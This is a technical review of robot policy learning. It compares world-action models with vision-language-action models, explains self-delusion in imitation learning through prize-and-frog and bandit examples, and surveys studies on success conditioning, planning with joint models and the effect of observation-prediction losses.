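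Cosmos Policy uses a related denoising loss and leaves the architecture of its video generator unchanged. It repeats the action numbers to fill a block the size of a compressed video frame, which the generator then processes like any other frame.

DreamZero plans 1.6 seconds at a time on its two-armed robot. After each stretch, real camera images replace the imagined ones in its memory, so the next prediction doesn't take mistakes in the imagined video as input. A basic version was too slow, taking 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement, but the engineers reduced this to 0.15 seconds. One of their changes was to train the network to produce clean actions while the video is still mostly noise. On a table-clearing task, this version reached 74% progress in a single denoising step, against 83% for the normal version in four steps, so useful actions evidently don't require a finished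 video.

Most of these systems adapt an existing video generator. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes LingBot-VA 2.0, which is instead pretrained on video and actions together. The system first learns a shared representation of both, including "latent actions" extracted from unlabeled video. The policy is then trained to predict several segments ahead.

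### Comparing whole systems

Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on a two-armed robot in places and with objects absent from its training data. It averaged 62.2% progress on familiar tasks, against 27.4% for the best VLA. On ten new tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. The VLAs in these comparisons were also trained on thousands of hours of additional robot data. VLAs trained only on DreamZero's 500 hours made almost no progress, and making them larger did not help.

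These gaps are too large for model size or the amount of robot data to explain. They could still come from the video pretraining, the observation loss or both. DreamZero's performance clearly depended on the quality of its generated video, since most of its failures began with a wrong video that the robot then followed accurately. Its advantage shrank after further training on particular tasks. It did much better than the VLAs at packing fruit but about the same at folding shirts and clearing tables.

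Zhang, Li and colleagues at Huawei and the University of Toronto compared a wider range of systems on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus, which uses one robot arm, and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which uses two. Both change existing tasks by varying the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the objects on the table. The main VLA was Physical Intelligence's π0.5. MOTUS is a hybrid that has a video generator but produces its actions in another part of the network.

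| System | Type | LIBERO, original → altered | RoboTwin 2.0, original → altered | Time per inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 96.9% → 85.7% | 78.4% → 58.6% | 0.06 s |
| X-VLA | VLA | 98.1% → 71.4% | 65.6% → 53.1% | 0.20 s |
| MOTUS | hybrid | not tested | 87.0% → 71.5% | 1.18 s |
| GE-Act | WAM | 94.4% → 80.3% | not tested | 0.30 s |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | 98.5% → 82.2% | not tested | 0.39 s |
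| LingBot-VA | WAM | not tested | 92.1% → 74.2% | 0.48 s on a real robot, 5.23 s in this test |

The best system on altered scenes was a WAM on RoboTwin and a VLA on LIBERO. LingBot-VA beat π0.5 by 15.6 points on the altered RoboTwin tasks, but it also led by 13.7 points on the original ones, so most of its lead came from better overall performance rather than greater resistance to change. On LIBERO, altering the scenes lowered Cosmos Policy's score by 16.3 points and π0.5's by only 11.2.

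LingBot-VA did well with altered lighting, image noise and extra objects, but its success rate fell to 28.9% when the camera moved, compared with 45.6% for π0.5. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that video pretraining helps little when the geometry of the scene changes. The WAMs also took at least 4.8 times as long per inference as π0.5.

These scores can't isolate the effect of the observation loss, because the systems also differ in their starting networks, training data and fine-tuning, any of which could raise or lower a score. After its video pretraining, Cosmos Policy trained only on demonstrations of the test tasks. π0.5 also trained on data from many robots, web images and verbal instructions. LingBot-VA trained on about 16,000 hours of robot recordings before training on the test tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues also had to fine-tune π0.5 for RoboTwin themselves, but tested the developers'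 own versions of the other systems.

Removing one ingredient at a time is more informative. Cosmos Policy does this in simulation with the number of training steps held constant. Without the losses on future states and values, average success fell by 1.5 points. With those losses but without the video pretraining, it fell by 3.9 points. On a real shirt-folding task, the version without pretraining scored 18.7 points lower and moved jerkily enough to risk damaging the robot. For this model, the video pretraining contributed more than the extra losses, and the 1.5 points include any gain from predicting values. Fast-WAM and the design study by Tang and colleagues apply the same approach specifically to video prediction.

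## The case that a policy can mistake its own actions for evidence

Demonstrators often know things that their recordings leave out. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that isn't visible. In recordings of these drivers, high speed is a sign of a dry road. A car trained to imitate them doesn't have the forecast, so its own speed is not evidence about ice. But if it interprets its own past speed the way it learned to interpret theirs, it will mistake driving fast for evidence that the road is dry and keep driving fast.

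Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. Their argument applies equally to a policy that predicts only actions, but the error looks like a consequence of predicting observations because they describe it as a problem for models of whole trajectories.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with even odds. An expert knows which box $\theta$ holds the prize and always opens it. A model trains on records of which box $a$ the expert opened and its contents $o$, but the records don't include $\theta$.

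The model predicts the expert correctly. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model gives the prize a probability of 1, which is correct because the expert's choice reveals $\theta$.

Now the model plays by itself. It picks a box with the same even odds and opens, say, box 1. Its history is then identical to one of the expert's, so it again gives the prize a probability of 1, although the true probability is one half. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2.

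$\theta$ is a confounder, a hidden common cause that influences both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. The model, however, made its choice without knowing $\theta$, so that choice carries no information about $\theta$. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the distinction with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Finding the sprinkler running is evidence about the season, but turning it on yourself is not, although you can still expect the pavement to be slippery.

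In the notation of the first section, an action of this second kind is $do(a)$. After $do(a)$, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is still one half, and so is the probability of finding it. Once the model has seen the contents, the two ways of treating its action give

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(a \mid \theta),$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

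The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so dividing each box's value by the total for both boxes gives the probabilities. The formulas differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would open box $a$ if the prize were in box $\theta$. That factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acted, but not when the model did.

Choosing the right formula requires knowing what causes what. Suppose that a host waited for the player's choice and then put the prize in that box. The choice would then determine where the prize is, and the model would be right to expect it there. But the records would look the same as before, so no number of them could distinguish the two cases.

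### When the expert and the evidence are both unreliable

No record of the original game shows what to do after finding a frog, just as no recording in Yu's coin example shows a locked door. Adding noise to the game supplies the missing examples. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90% of the time, and the player sees only a signal, "prize" or "frog", that is correct 70% of the time. The prize stays in its box, and the player then chooses again.

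The model opens box 1 at random and sees "frog". If it treats its choice as the expert's, its probability that the prize is in box 1 is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = 0.79.$$

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability is $0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.30$. The same numbers come from counting what happens in a thousand games of each kind:

| | Expert chooses first | Model chooses first, at random |
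|---|---|---|
| Games that begin with box 1 and "frog" | 170 | 250 |
| Of these, prize is in box 1 | 135 (79%) | 75 (30%) |
| Of these, expert would open box 1 next | 125 (74%) | 85 (34%) |

When an expert opens box 1 and sees "frog", the signal is usually wrong, so the expert usually opens box 1 again. A model trained on the expert's games learns to open box 1 again 74% of the time. In the model's own games, an expert who took over after the same first move would do so only 34% of the time.

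The error grows each time the model opens box 1 and sees "frog", because its odds in favor of box 1 rise by a factor of $9 \times 3/7$, or about 3.9. After three such rounds, it gives box 1 a probability of 98%, when the correct figure is 7%. Once the model strongly favors the wrong box, its own choices strengthen that belief at a rate set by the expert's reliability, while the signals weaken it at a rate set by theirs. Over a long game with two boxes, the wrong belief therefore tends to grow if the expert is right more often than the signal, and to fade if the signal is right more often.

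The 34% policy draws a value of $\theta$ from its current belief, then acts as the expert would if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against reward. Ortega and colleagues derive it by treating past actions as interventions, and note that it converges to the expert's behavior under broad conditions. The 74% policy can follow the same two steps, but it draws $\theta$ from the wrong belief.

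They illustrate the difference with five slot machines (a five-armed bandit). The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time. In one run, a model that conditioned on its own actions pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. In another run it settled on arm 1 after a lucky start, and in a third it mostly pulled arm 2. The model that treated its actions as interventions tried several arms in each of its three runs and then mostly pulled arm 1. These six short runs illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs.

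### Action-only policies make the same mistake

The 74% in the table is the frequency of an action in the expert's recordings. Behavior cloning learns exactly that frequency, and so does a joint model, as Yu's theorem implies. Neither network needs to represent boxes or beliefs to do this. The error arises because the history contains the policy's own past actions but looks just like a history that the expert produced.

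Vuorio and colleagues tested this on the same five-armed bandit. They trained a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, to predict only the expert's actions. They generated new demonstrations for every update so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. The network closely matched the policy that conditioning predicts, both on the expert's histories and when it chose its own actions. When it chose its own actions, it did much worse than the expert. A policy can therefore make this error in full without being trained to predict observations.

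The observation loss adds a visible forecast. If a joint model opens box 1, sees "frog" and opens box 1 again, it gives "prize" a probability of 0.69, when the correct probability is 0.42. An action-only policy makes the same choice but outputs no forecast. If nothing uses the forecast, the two behave alike. An engineer could use it as a warning sign, since forecasts that are consistently too optimistic after the policy's own actions suggest self-delusion.

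The forecast does harm when a system uses it to choose actions. In the original game, a planner that relied on the joint model would predict that opening any box was certain to win the prize. It would therefore refuse an offer of 80% of the prize's value to walk away, and open a box worth only half the prize on average.

Removing past actions from the input prevents this error, but a policy with no memory also can't learn from earlier observations. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, using two simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed. The learner for one robot saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow, and the learner for the other found out its target partway through the episode. Behavior cloning did poorly from the current state alone, and worse on average when it could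 also read the last five steps. DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches, did not show a similar drop when given history.

Reinforcement learning avoids the error for a related reason. The learner trains on games it plays itself, so they follow the right-hand column of the table, where box 1 and "frog" means the prize is probably in box 2. With one choice left and a reward for finding the prize, an ideal reinforcement learner would always switch.

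### Asking what the expert would have done

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose also has the learner play its own games during training. Each game starts with a random $\theta$, which the expert sees and the learner does not. At each step:

1. The learner predicts the expert's next action and samples its own action from that prediction.
2. The expert says what they would have done at that point, and the learner incurs a loss for having given that action a low probability.
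3. The learner's action, not the expert's, goes to the environment and into the history.
4. The environment responds, and the learner can also incur a loss for predicting the response badly.

They call the second step counterfactual teaching, because it scores the learner on an action that nobody takes. The fourth step is factual teaching. In the noisy game, after the learner opens box 1 and sees "frog", the expert would answer "box 1" 34% of the time, so the learner learns the right probability. They say that training on the action loss might be enough, and that the observation loss, which trains the learner to predict observations, could be a useful addition.

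Counterfactual teaching and DAgger both require an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to whatever situation the learner creates. Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to an older interactive method. People usually use such methods because a learner's mistakes lead it to unfamiliar states. That problem shrinks as the learner's predictions improve, but self-delusion remains even if the learner predicts the expert's recordings perfectly.

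Recordings alone can't provide this teaching. If the learner opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize in that game was probably somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left the offline case open and expected any solution to need assumptions about the hidden cause.

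Vuorio and colleagues later proved that recordings can be enough under strong assumptions: the hidden fact stays fixed throughout each recording, there are infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and every action recurs in every state. Their practical method first trains a model to predict observations in the learner's own exploratory attempts, where actions don't depend on the hidden fact. It then uses that model to train a second network to infer the hidden fact from how the world responds. Finally, the policy learns from the expert's recordings, with that inference as an extra input.

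They tried it on a lunar lander whose engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with an unknown target speed and a four-legged robot with an unknown goal. It clearly outperformed ordinary behavior cloning on all three, matched DAgger on two and came close on the third. Predicting observations was therefore part of the solution. It worked because the data came from the learner's own actions and the method kept the evidence in observations separate from the evidence in actions, neither of which is true of an observation loss on the expert's recordings.

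Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also avoid the error without any observation loss. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning (2023)* trains one to predict a bandit's best arm from a log of pulls and rewards. The pulls in the training logs don't depend on which arm is best, and the paper proves that under this condition, with exact training, the transformer's choices follow Thompson sampling. In tests on five-armed bandits, it did as well as algorithms designed for exploration. However, training required labels identifying the best arm.

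### When nothing relevant is hidden

If the model can see everything the expert used to decide, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. A player who can see through the boxes learns nothing more about the prize from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues add that the error can be negligible if the observations reveal the task, and that this may be true in many practical domains. A camera image often shows a robot what it needs to do. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders (2022)* gives an algorithm that uses a causal diagram to determine whether imitation is possible when the expert and the imitator observe different things.

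Between these extremes, the size of the error is hard to guess. Swamy and colleagues calculated how the two kinds of policy would play the five-armed bandit for 2,000 rounds at many levels of noise. The policy that intervened matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The policy that conditioned matched the expert only at some noise levels, with a sharp boundary between success and failure. Where it failed, it could repeat its first arm indefinitely and be right in only one game out of five. It succeeded at more noise levels when the expert made more mistakes, because each action then carried less evidence. Vuorio and colleagues also expect the largest errors when experts are consistent and the world's responses are noisy. This is a problem for people collecting demonstrations, who usually want consistent experts.

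Another option is to give the demonstrator less information. An expert who doesn't know where the prize is would open a box, see a frog and often try the other one, and a policy could safely copy that. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people use a robot to insert pegs while software hid the shape of the hole from them, but the recordings kept the full images. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, the policy inserted two unfamiliar shapes in 100% and 96% of attempts, compared with 20% and 17% when the experts could see the hole. This supports showing a policy how to search, but it doesn't test self-delusion, because the recordings contained everything the ordinary experts saw.

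Terminal agents could face the problem more directly. In the first section's example, demonstrators run `git reset --hard` only when they have a backup. If an agent runs it without one, its history still suggests that a backup exists, so the agent may carry on as if its files were safe.

### Related behavior in language models

Language models train on text by people who knew things they didn't write down. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a correction that it has tacos instead, and says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. A person who says what is on a menu has usually read it, so a model that treats its own statement as if a person had written it would take it as evidence of what is on the menu.

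Experiments have found related behavior, but in none of them did researchers hide a fact from the model and then check what it inferred from its own action. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numerical values, asked them to keep a running total over many turns, and replaced their earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. This resembles self-delusion if the hidden cause is how careful the writer is, since earlier mistakes suggest a careless writer. Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. That may be because of the reinforcement learning, or because these models work out each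 turn afresh.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma2 models on a bandit task. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action in its history 96% of the time, even if that action gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the action that had given the best rewards so far. They suspect that supervised pretraining causes the smaller model to repeat frequent actions.

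A model is sometimes less likely to repeat an action when its history shows that it has already taken it. *DeLoop* (2026) examines 150 points at which a Qwen3-8B agent had started to loop. The model issued the action again in 73.9% of completions when the history only proposed the action, and in 16.5% when the history showed that the agent had already run it and included the result. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts repetition only where a demonstrator would have repeated the action. A programmer who has just read a file usually moves on, unlike a gambler who knows the best arm and keeps pulling it.

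## The case that only comparing actions makes a policy different

The policies in the previous section repeat bad choices because they do what a demonstrator would have done after the same history. Yu argues that action-only policies and joint models both do this, and that a policy becomes different in kind only when it works out what each available action would lead to and picks the best one. A joint model may have everything it needs to make this comparison but never make it.

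### One model, three policies

In the earlier example, the player goes left 70% of the time. Suppose the goal is now to keep the door closed. Going left keeps it closed 10% of the time, and going right keeps it closed 80% of the time. A joint model that has learned the recordings exactly can be used to build three policies.

- **Imitation** samples an action as often as the player took it, so it goes right 30% of the time.
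- **Conditioning** fixes the future to "closed" and samples an action that goes with it. The door stayed closed in 31% of recordings, and the player had gone right in 0.24/0.31 = 77% of those.
- **Comparison** sets the action to left, then to right, and calculates the chance of a closed door after each. It always goes right.

The table adds a second player, who faces the same door but goes left 99% of the time.

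| | Player goes left 70% | | Player goes left 99% | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | **Right** | **Door closed** | **Right** | **Door closed** |
| Imitation | 30% | 31% | 1% | 11% |
| Conditioning on "closed" | 77% | 64% | 7% | 15% |
| Comparison | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Conditioning does badly with the second player because inverse dynamics mixes an action's effect with the demonstrator's habits. If nothing relevant is hidden, Yu writes the probability of an action given a future $y$ as

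$$p(a \mid h, y) = \frac{p(a \mid h)\,P(y \mid h, do(a))}{\sum_b p(b \mid h)\,P(y \mid h, do(b))}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the player takes an action multiplied by the probability that the action leads to the outcome. For the first player, the odds of right over left are (0.30/0.70) × (0.8/0.1), or about 3.4. For the second, they are (0.01/0.99) × (0.8/0.1), or about 0.08. A robot that imagines a successful future and infers an action from it can therefore favor a poor action that its demonstrators took often.

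### How much conditioning on success can achieve

Many systems train on successful attempts alone, which amounts to conditioning on success. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the relative gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(a)]}{\left(\mathbb{E}_a[Q(a)]\right)^2},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the success rate after action $a$, and the variance and average are over the demonstrator's choices. For the first player this is 1.07, which matches the rise from 31% to 64%. The gain almost disappears when actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, a demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement.

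This guarantee applies to exact conditioning on a fixed definition of success. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) found that existing methods that label each attempt with the outcome it reached, then imitate the attempt, do not necessarily improve the policy.

Conditioning can also be repeated, with each new policy as the next demonstrator. Brun and Sun prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) that, under broad conditions, this converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. In the door example, each round multiplies the odds of going right by eight, so the probability rises from 30% to 77%, then 96%, then over 99%. In Russo's two-action example, the probability would take about 110 rounds to reach 90%. In tasks with several steps, each round depends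 on how well the latest policy does, which usually requires collecting new attempts and makes the method a form of reinforcement learning.

### Getting consequences out of a joint model

Many robot models forecast the future before they choose an action, so the forecast cannot depend on the choice. At the door, such a forecast gives "closed" a probability of 0.31, whichever action the robot is considering. Yu shows that no amount of training can fix this. Let $g$ be the forecast and $\rho$ the proportions in which we ask about each action. The average error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

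$$I_\rho(A; Y \mid h) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\rho(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,g(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

where $P_\rho$ is the average outcome over those actions. Training can reduce the second term to zero. The first measures how much the outcome depends on the chosen action, and $g$ does not appear in it. If we ask about left and right equally often, the first term is 0.40 bits. A model that takes the action as an input can bring the whole error to zero.

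The full joint model contains more than the forecast, because it also includes the inverse model. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(y \mid h, a) = \frac{p(y \mid h)\,p(a \mid h, y)}{p(a \mid h)}.$$

For going right and a closed door, this gives 0.31 × 0.774/0.30 = 0.80, which is correct. So a joint model can yield a forward model without further training, but Yu sets four conditions. The joint model must be accurate, and the demonstrators must have tried every action under consideration, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. Nothing outside the history can have influenced both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome. The game with the prize and the frog violates this condition, because the expert knew where the prize was. An action must also have the same effect when the system sets it as when the demonstrator chose it.

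Even if all of this is true, a system that samples a future and then infers an action will go right only 30% of the time.

### Beam search with a different score

Janner and colleagues had shown in 2021 how one kind of joint model can serve all three purposes. Their Trajectory Transformer turns every number in a state, action or reward into a token by dividing its range into bins. Its beam search then chooses an action in four steps:

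1. Start from the current state and extend it by every possible next token.
2. Keep a fixed number of the most probable sequences and discard the rest.
3. Extend the survivors again, and repeat until they reach the planned length.
4. Execute the first action of the best sequence, observe the real result and search again.

Used like this to imitate, after training on expert recordings, the search matched or slightly exceeded the expert's score on two simulated walking robots.

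To plan toward a goal, Janner and colleagues put the desired final state at the start of the sequence, so every later prediction could depend on it. The search still ranked sequences by probability, so this is a form of conditioning. The method found routes through a simulated map of four rooms without using any rewards.

Reward-seeking required a different way of ranking sequences. The search still used probability to propose whole steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and an estimate of the reward still to come, but it kept the sequences with the highest total of predicted rewards plus that estimate. This only approximates the comparison that Yu describes, because the search ranks individual imagined sequences instead of averaging over the world's possible responses.

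Janner and colleagues tested reward-seeking on nine sets of recordings from three simulated robots. Averaging their scores by type of recording shows where it helped:

| Recordings | Behavior cloning | Decision transformer | Trajectory Transformer, reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one half-trained policy | 61.4 | 61.4 | 62.3 |
| From all of that policy's training so far | 22.9 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
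| Half-trained policy mixed with an expert | 58.7 | 100.8 | 102.3 |

The search gained almost nothing over cloning where the behavior was uniformly mediocre, but a great deal where good and bad attempts were mixed. The decision transformer, which conditions on a high total reward, came within 2 points of the search on two of the three types and trailed it by 10 on the other, so the results on these tasks are only a modest reason to prefer comparing actions to conditioning on reward.

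The two differed more clearly on a set of maze tasks, which required joining parts of different recordings because none showed a complete solution. The decision transformer averaged 11.8 and behavior cloning 10.9. The Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0 after Janner and colleagues replaced its own estimate of future reward with one from a reinforcement learning method, which scored 63.2 by itself. The search and the substituted estimate both contributed, so predicting observations doesn't explain the whole gain.

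### Beating a weak demonstrator

Yu proves that exact planning closes the whole gap between a demonstrator and the best available policy. In the door example, that gap is 49 percentage points, from the demonstrator's 31% to the best policy's 80%. The proof requires the model to be right about every action at every history a candidate policy could reach, and the search to find the best policy. If the demonstrator already follows the best policy, planning can't improve on imitation.

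Reinforcement learning can beat a demonstrator without predicting observations. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) finds that learning from recorded rewards can work significantly better than cloning when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy. On long tasks, a policy trained on noisy, mediocre data with rewards can even outperform one trained on expert demonstrations without rewards.

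A learner that can also try out actions has a further advantage. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports an average success rate of 0.93 for reinforcement learning that began with ten demonstrations, compared with 0.70 for imitating those ten and 0.89 for imitating a hundred. The policy trained with reinforcement learning also finished its tasks in fewer steps. Without the demonstrations, however, reinforcement learning collapsed on roughly half the tasks.

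Yu constructs a case in which trying an action is the only way to do well. There are two actions, and the demonstrator always takes the first, which gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. The recordings are identical in both worlds, so any method that learns only from them must take the second action with the same probability $p$ in each. Compared with the best choice, it loses $(1-p)/2$ in the first world and $p/2$ in the second. The larger of these losses is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it is 1/4. Imitation sets $p$ to 0, so it loses 1/2 in the first world. A learner that can try the second action once can tell which world it is in and choose correctly from then on.

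The lower bound of 1/4 also applies to a planner that has only the recordings, so comparing actions is not enough by itself. If the recordings don't determine what an action does, the learner needs either to try it or to make a justified assumption about its effect.

### Errors in the predicted consequences

When a policy chooses actions by their predicted consequences, errors in the predictions can lead to bad choices. Suppose the door model wrongly predicts that going left has an 85% chance of keeping the door closed. The planner then goes left every time, and the door stays closed only 10% of the time, compared with 31% under imitation. Yu acknowledges the related danger that a policy chosen for its predicted results may enter situations the recordings don't cover.

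Current robot models often fail to distinguish good actions from bad ones. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations and replayed them in simulation to see which attempts failed. The released Cosmos Policy model predicted success for 79% of the 484 failures. It gave failing actions an average value of 0.601, compared with 0.603 for successful actions from the same starting points. Xu and colleagues prove, for a simplified predictor, that if the data contain only one action in each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the data as well as one that uses it.

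Training on the altered attempts and their real outcomes reduced false predictions of success to between 30% and 43% across four runs. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of failures, the gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with failures from the policy's ordinary attempts. This fits Yu's argument, since an altered replay changes the action but not the situation, although the two sets also contained different kinds of failure. Despite the better predictions, average task success was 96.6%, about the same as the 96.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

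*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026) measured how much a robot could gain by choosing better actions. At 48 decision points in simulated kitchens, the researchers sampled 16 actions from Cosmos Policy and carried out every one. Picking at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and picking with knowledge of the real outcomes succeeded 79.2% of the time. At 42 of the 48 points, the choice made no difference because all 16 actions succeeded or all 16 failed. In a separate test on 24 tasks, the model chose among four actions using its own value estimates and succeeded 66.8% of the time, versus 65.9% with a single sample. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

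Scoring actions differently may help. In *CAG-WAM*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the value of a predicted future in which the robot leaves the scene alone from the value of each candidate action. This doesn't change which candidate ranks highest, because the same amount is subtracted from each, but it shows whether an action is better than doing nothing. Their system succeeded on 74.2% of simulated kitchen tasks, against 71.5% for a version of Cosmos Policy. It used the score both for reinforcement learning and for revising weak actions at deployment, and either use could explain the gain.

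The best evidence for planning with these models comes from the real-robot tests in *Cosmos Policy*. When trained only on demonstrations, the model could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on a bag's slider. The researchers then trained it on 648 recorded attempts by several policies. Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks, though planning each two seconds of movement took about five seconds. Predicting the next observation and then judging it also worked better than judging the action directly.

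## What predicting observations changes in robot policies when data and model are matched

Most of the robot systems compared so far differ in their starting networks and training data as well as in what they predict. In 2026, several groups trained matched policies that differ in only one respect. Some removed the observation loss to see what it contributes during training. Others kept the loss and varied whether the policy could use a predicted future to choose actions at deployment. Their most common test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, which measures performance in distribution. They then test the same trained policies on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes, to measure performance out of distribution.

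### Removing the observation loss

Fast-WAM, published in March 2026, adds a 1-billion-parameter action branch to Wan2.2-5B, a pretrained 5-billion-parameter video generator. Attention lets each position in the network's input draw on other positions, but Yuan and colleagues prevented the actions from drawing on the future frames this way, even during training. The observation loss can therefore affect the actions only by changing the network's weights. Their control version drops only this loss.

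Removing the observation-prediction loss from Fast-WAM lowered success from 97.6% to 93.5% on LIBERO and from 91.8% to 83.8% on the 50 or so tasks of RoboTwin 2.0. The effect varied by task. In RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, success fell from 95% to 58% at handing over a block and from 58% to 28% at hanging up a mug, but stayed at 100% at grabbing a roller. On a real robot with 60 hours of towel-folding demonstrations, the version without the loss succeeded in only 10% of attempts, far fewer than the versions with it. The pretrained VLA π0.5 did best on that task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls Fast-WAM's real-world evidence limited, which is fair because it covers only one task.

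In *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran nominally the same comparison on the same kind of network. Their policy also scored 97.6% on LIBERO with the observation loss, but 81.9% without it, almost 12 points below Yuan and colleagues' corresponding score. On LIBERO-Plus, the loss raised success from 46.3% to 51.5%. Both groups found that the loss helps this architecture, but the size of the benefit depends on how each group trained it.

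Training a video generator on actions alone may also make it lose some of what it learned about motion in pretraining, so the observation loss could help by preserving that knowledge rather than by adding to it. This can't be the only benefit, because predicting observations also helped JEPA Policy, the 44-million-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch. Removing its future-prediction token and the associated loss gives exactly the action-only baseline. With three training runs per task, the baseline averaged 77.4% and the joint model 83.0%. The joint model's average was higher on every task, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 1 to 10 points. These figures use the best of 30 checkpoints from each run, which inflates both averages, but the gain was still 5.1 points at the last checkpoint.

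Xu and colleagues then separated the effect of training to predict observations from the effect of using the prediction to choose actions. Across eight tasks, the action-only policy averaged 73.8% and the full model 82.8%. When the policy could still use the prediction to choose actions but the observation loss could not change the shared layers, the average was 73.1%, so the whole gain disappeared. When the loss could change those layers but the policy could not use the prediction to choose actions, the average was 78.4%, about half the gain. Each task had only one run and individual task scores varied widely, so the order of these averages is better supported than their exact sizes.

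### When the loss helps and when it hurts

Tang and colleagues found in a design study published in September 2026 that the observation loss lowered in-distribution performance. They compared training objectives within one robot-learning framework, keeping the other settings fixed and training every policy independently. Their in-distribution benchmark, RoboCasa-GR1, has 24 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot and 24,000 demonstrations. Behavior cloning alone did best there, and every additional objective made the policy worse. They suggest that the extra objectives take up capacity the policy needs for actions.

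On LIBERO-Plus, cloning alone succeeded 77.96% of the time. Adding video generation, with no action as input, raised this to 81.22%. Adding forward dynamics helped only marginally, and adding inverse dynamics slightly reduced success. Video generation improved success by 13.3 points when the camera moved, but not when the robot's starting pose or the arrangement of objects changed.

It isn't clear why the in-distribution results conflict. Tang and colleagues had about 1,000 demonstrations per task, whereas LIBERO has about 50, so an extra training signal may have helped their policies less. But Xu and colleagues found their largest gain on a coffee-preparation task with 1,000 demonstrations, although one unusually poor baseline run inflated it. The studies also differ in their architectures and starting networks. Together, they show that predicting observations does not always improve a policy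 on familiar tasks.

Tang and colleagues offer a clue to the out-of-distribution gain. They measured the gradients of the two losses, which are the directions in which each loss would push the network's weights. The gradients for behavior cloning and video generation were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Let $g_{\text{act}}$ and $g_{\text{obs}}$ be the two gradients and $\eta$ the size of a small training step. A step that reduces only the observation loss changes the action loss to approximately

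$$L_{\text{act}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{obs}}) \approx L_{\text{act}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{act}} \cdot g_{\text{obs}}.$$

When the gradients are orthogonal, the last term is zero, so the step barely changes the fit to the demonstrated actions. It still changes the weights, so it can change what the policy does in scenes the demonstrations don't cover. This is consistent with Yu's theorem, which determines the best action probabilities only for histories in the demonstrations. The gradient of inverse dynamics was much closer to that of behavior cloning, and Tang and colleagues think this is why it acted more like extra training in predicting actions. In JEPA Policy, the gradients for observation prediction and behavior cloning were also almost orthogonal.

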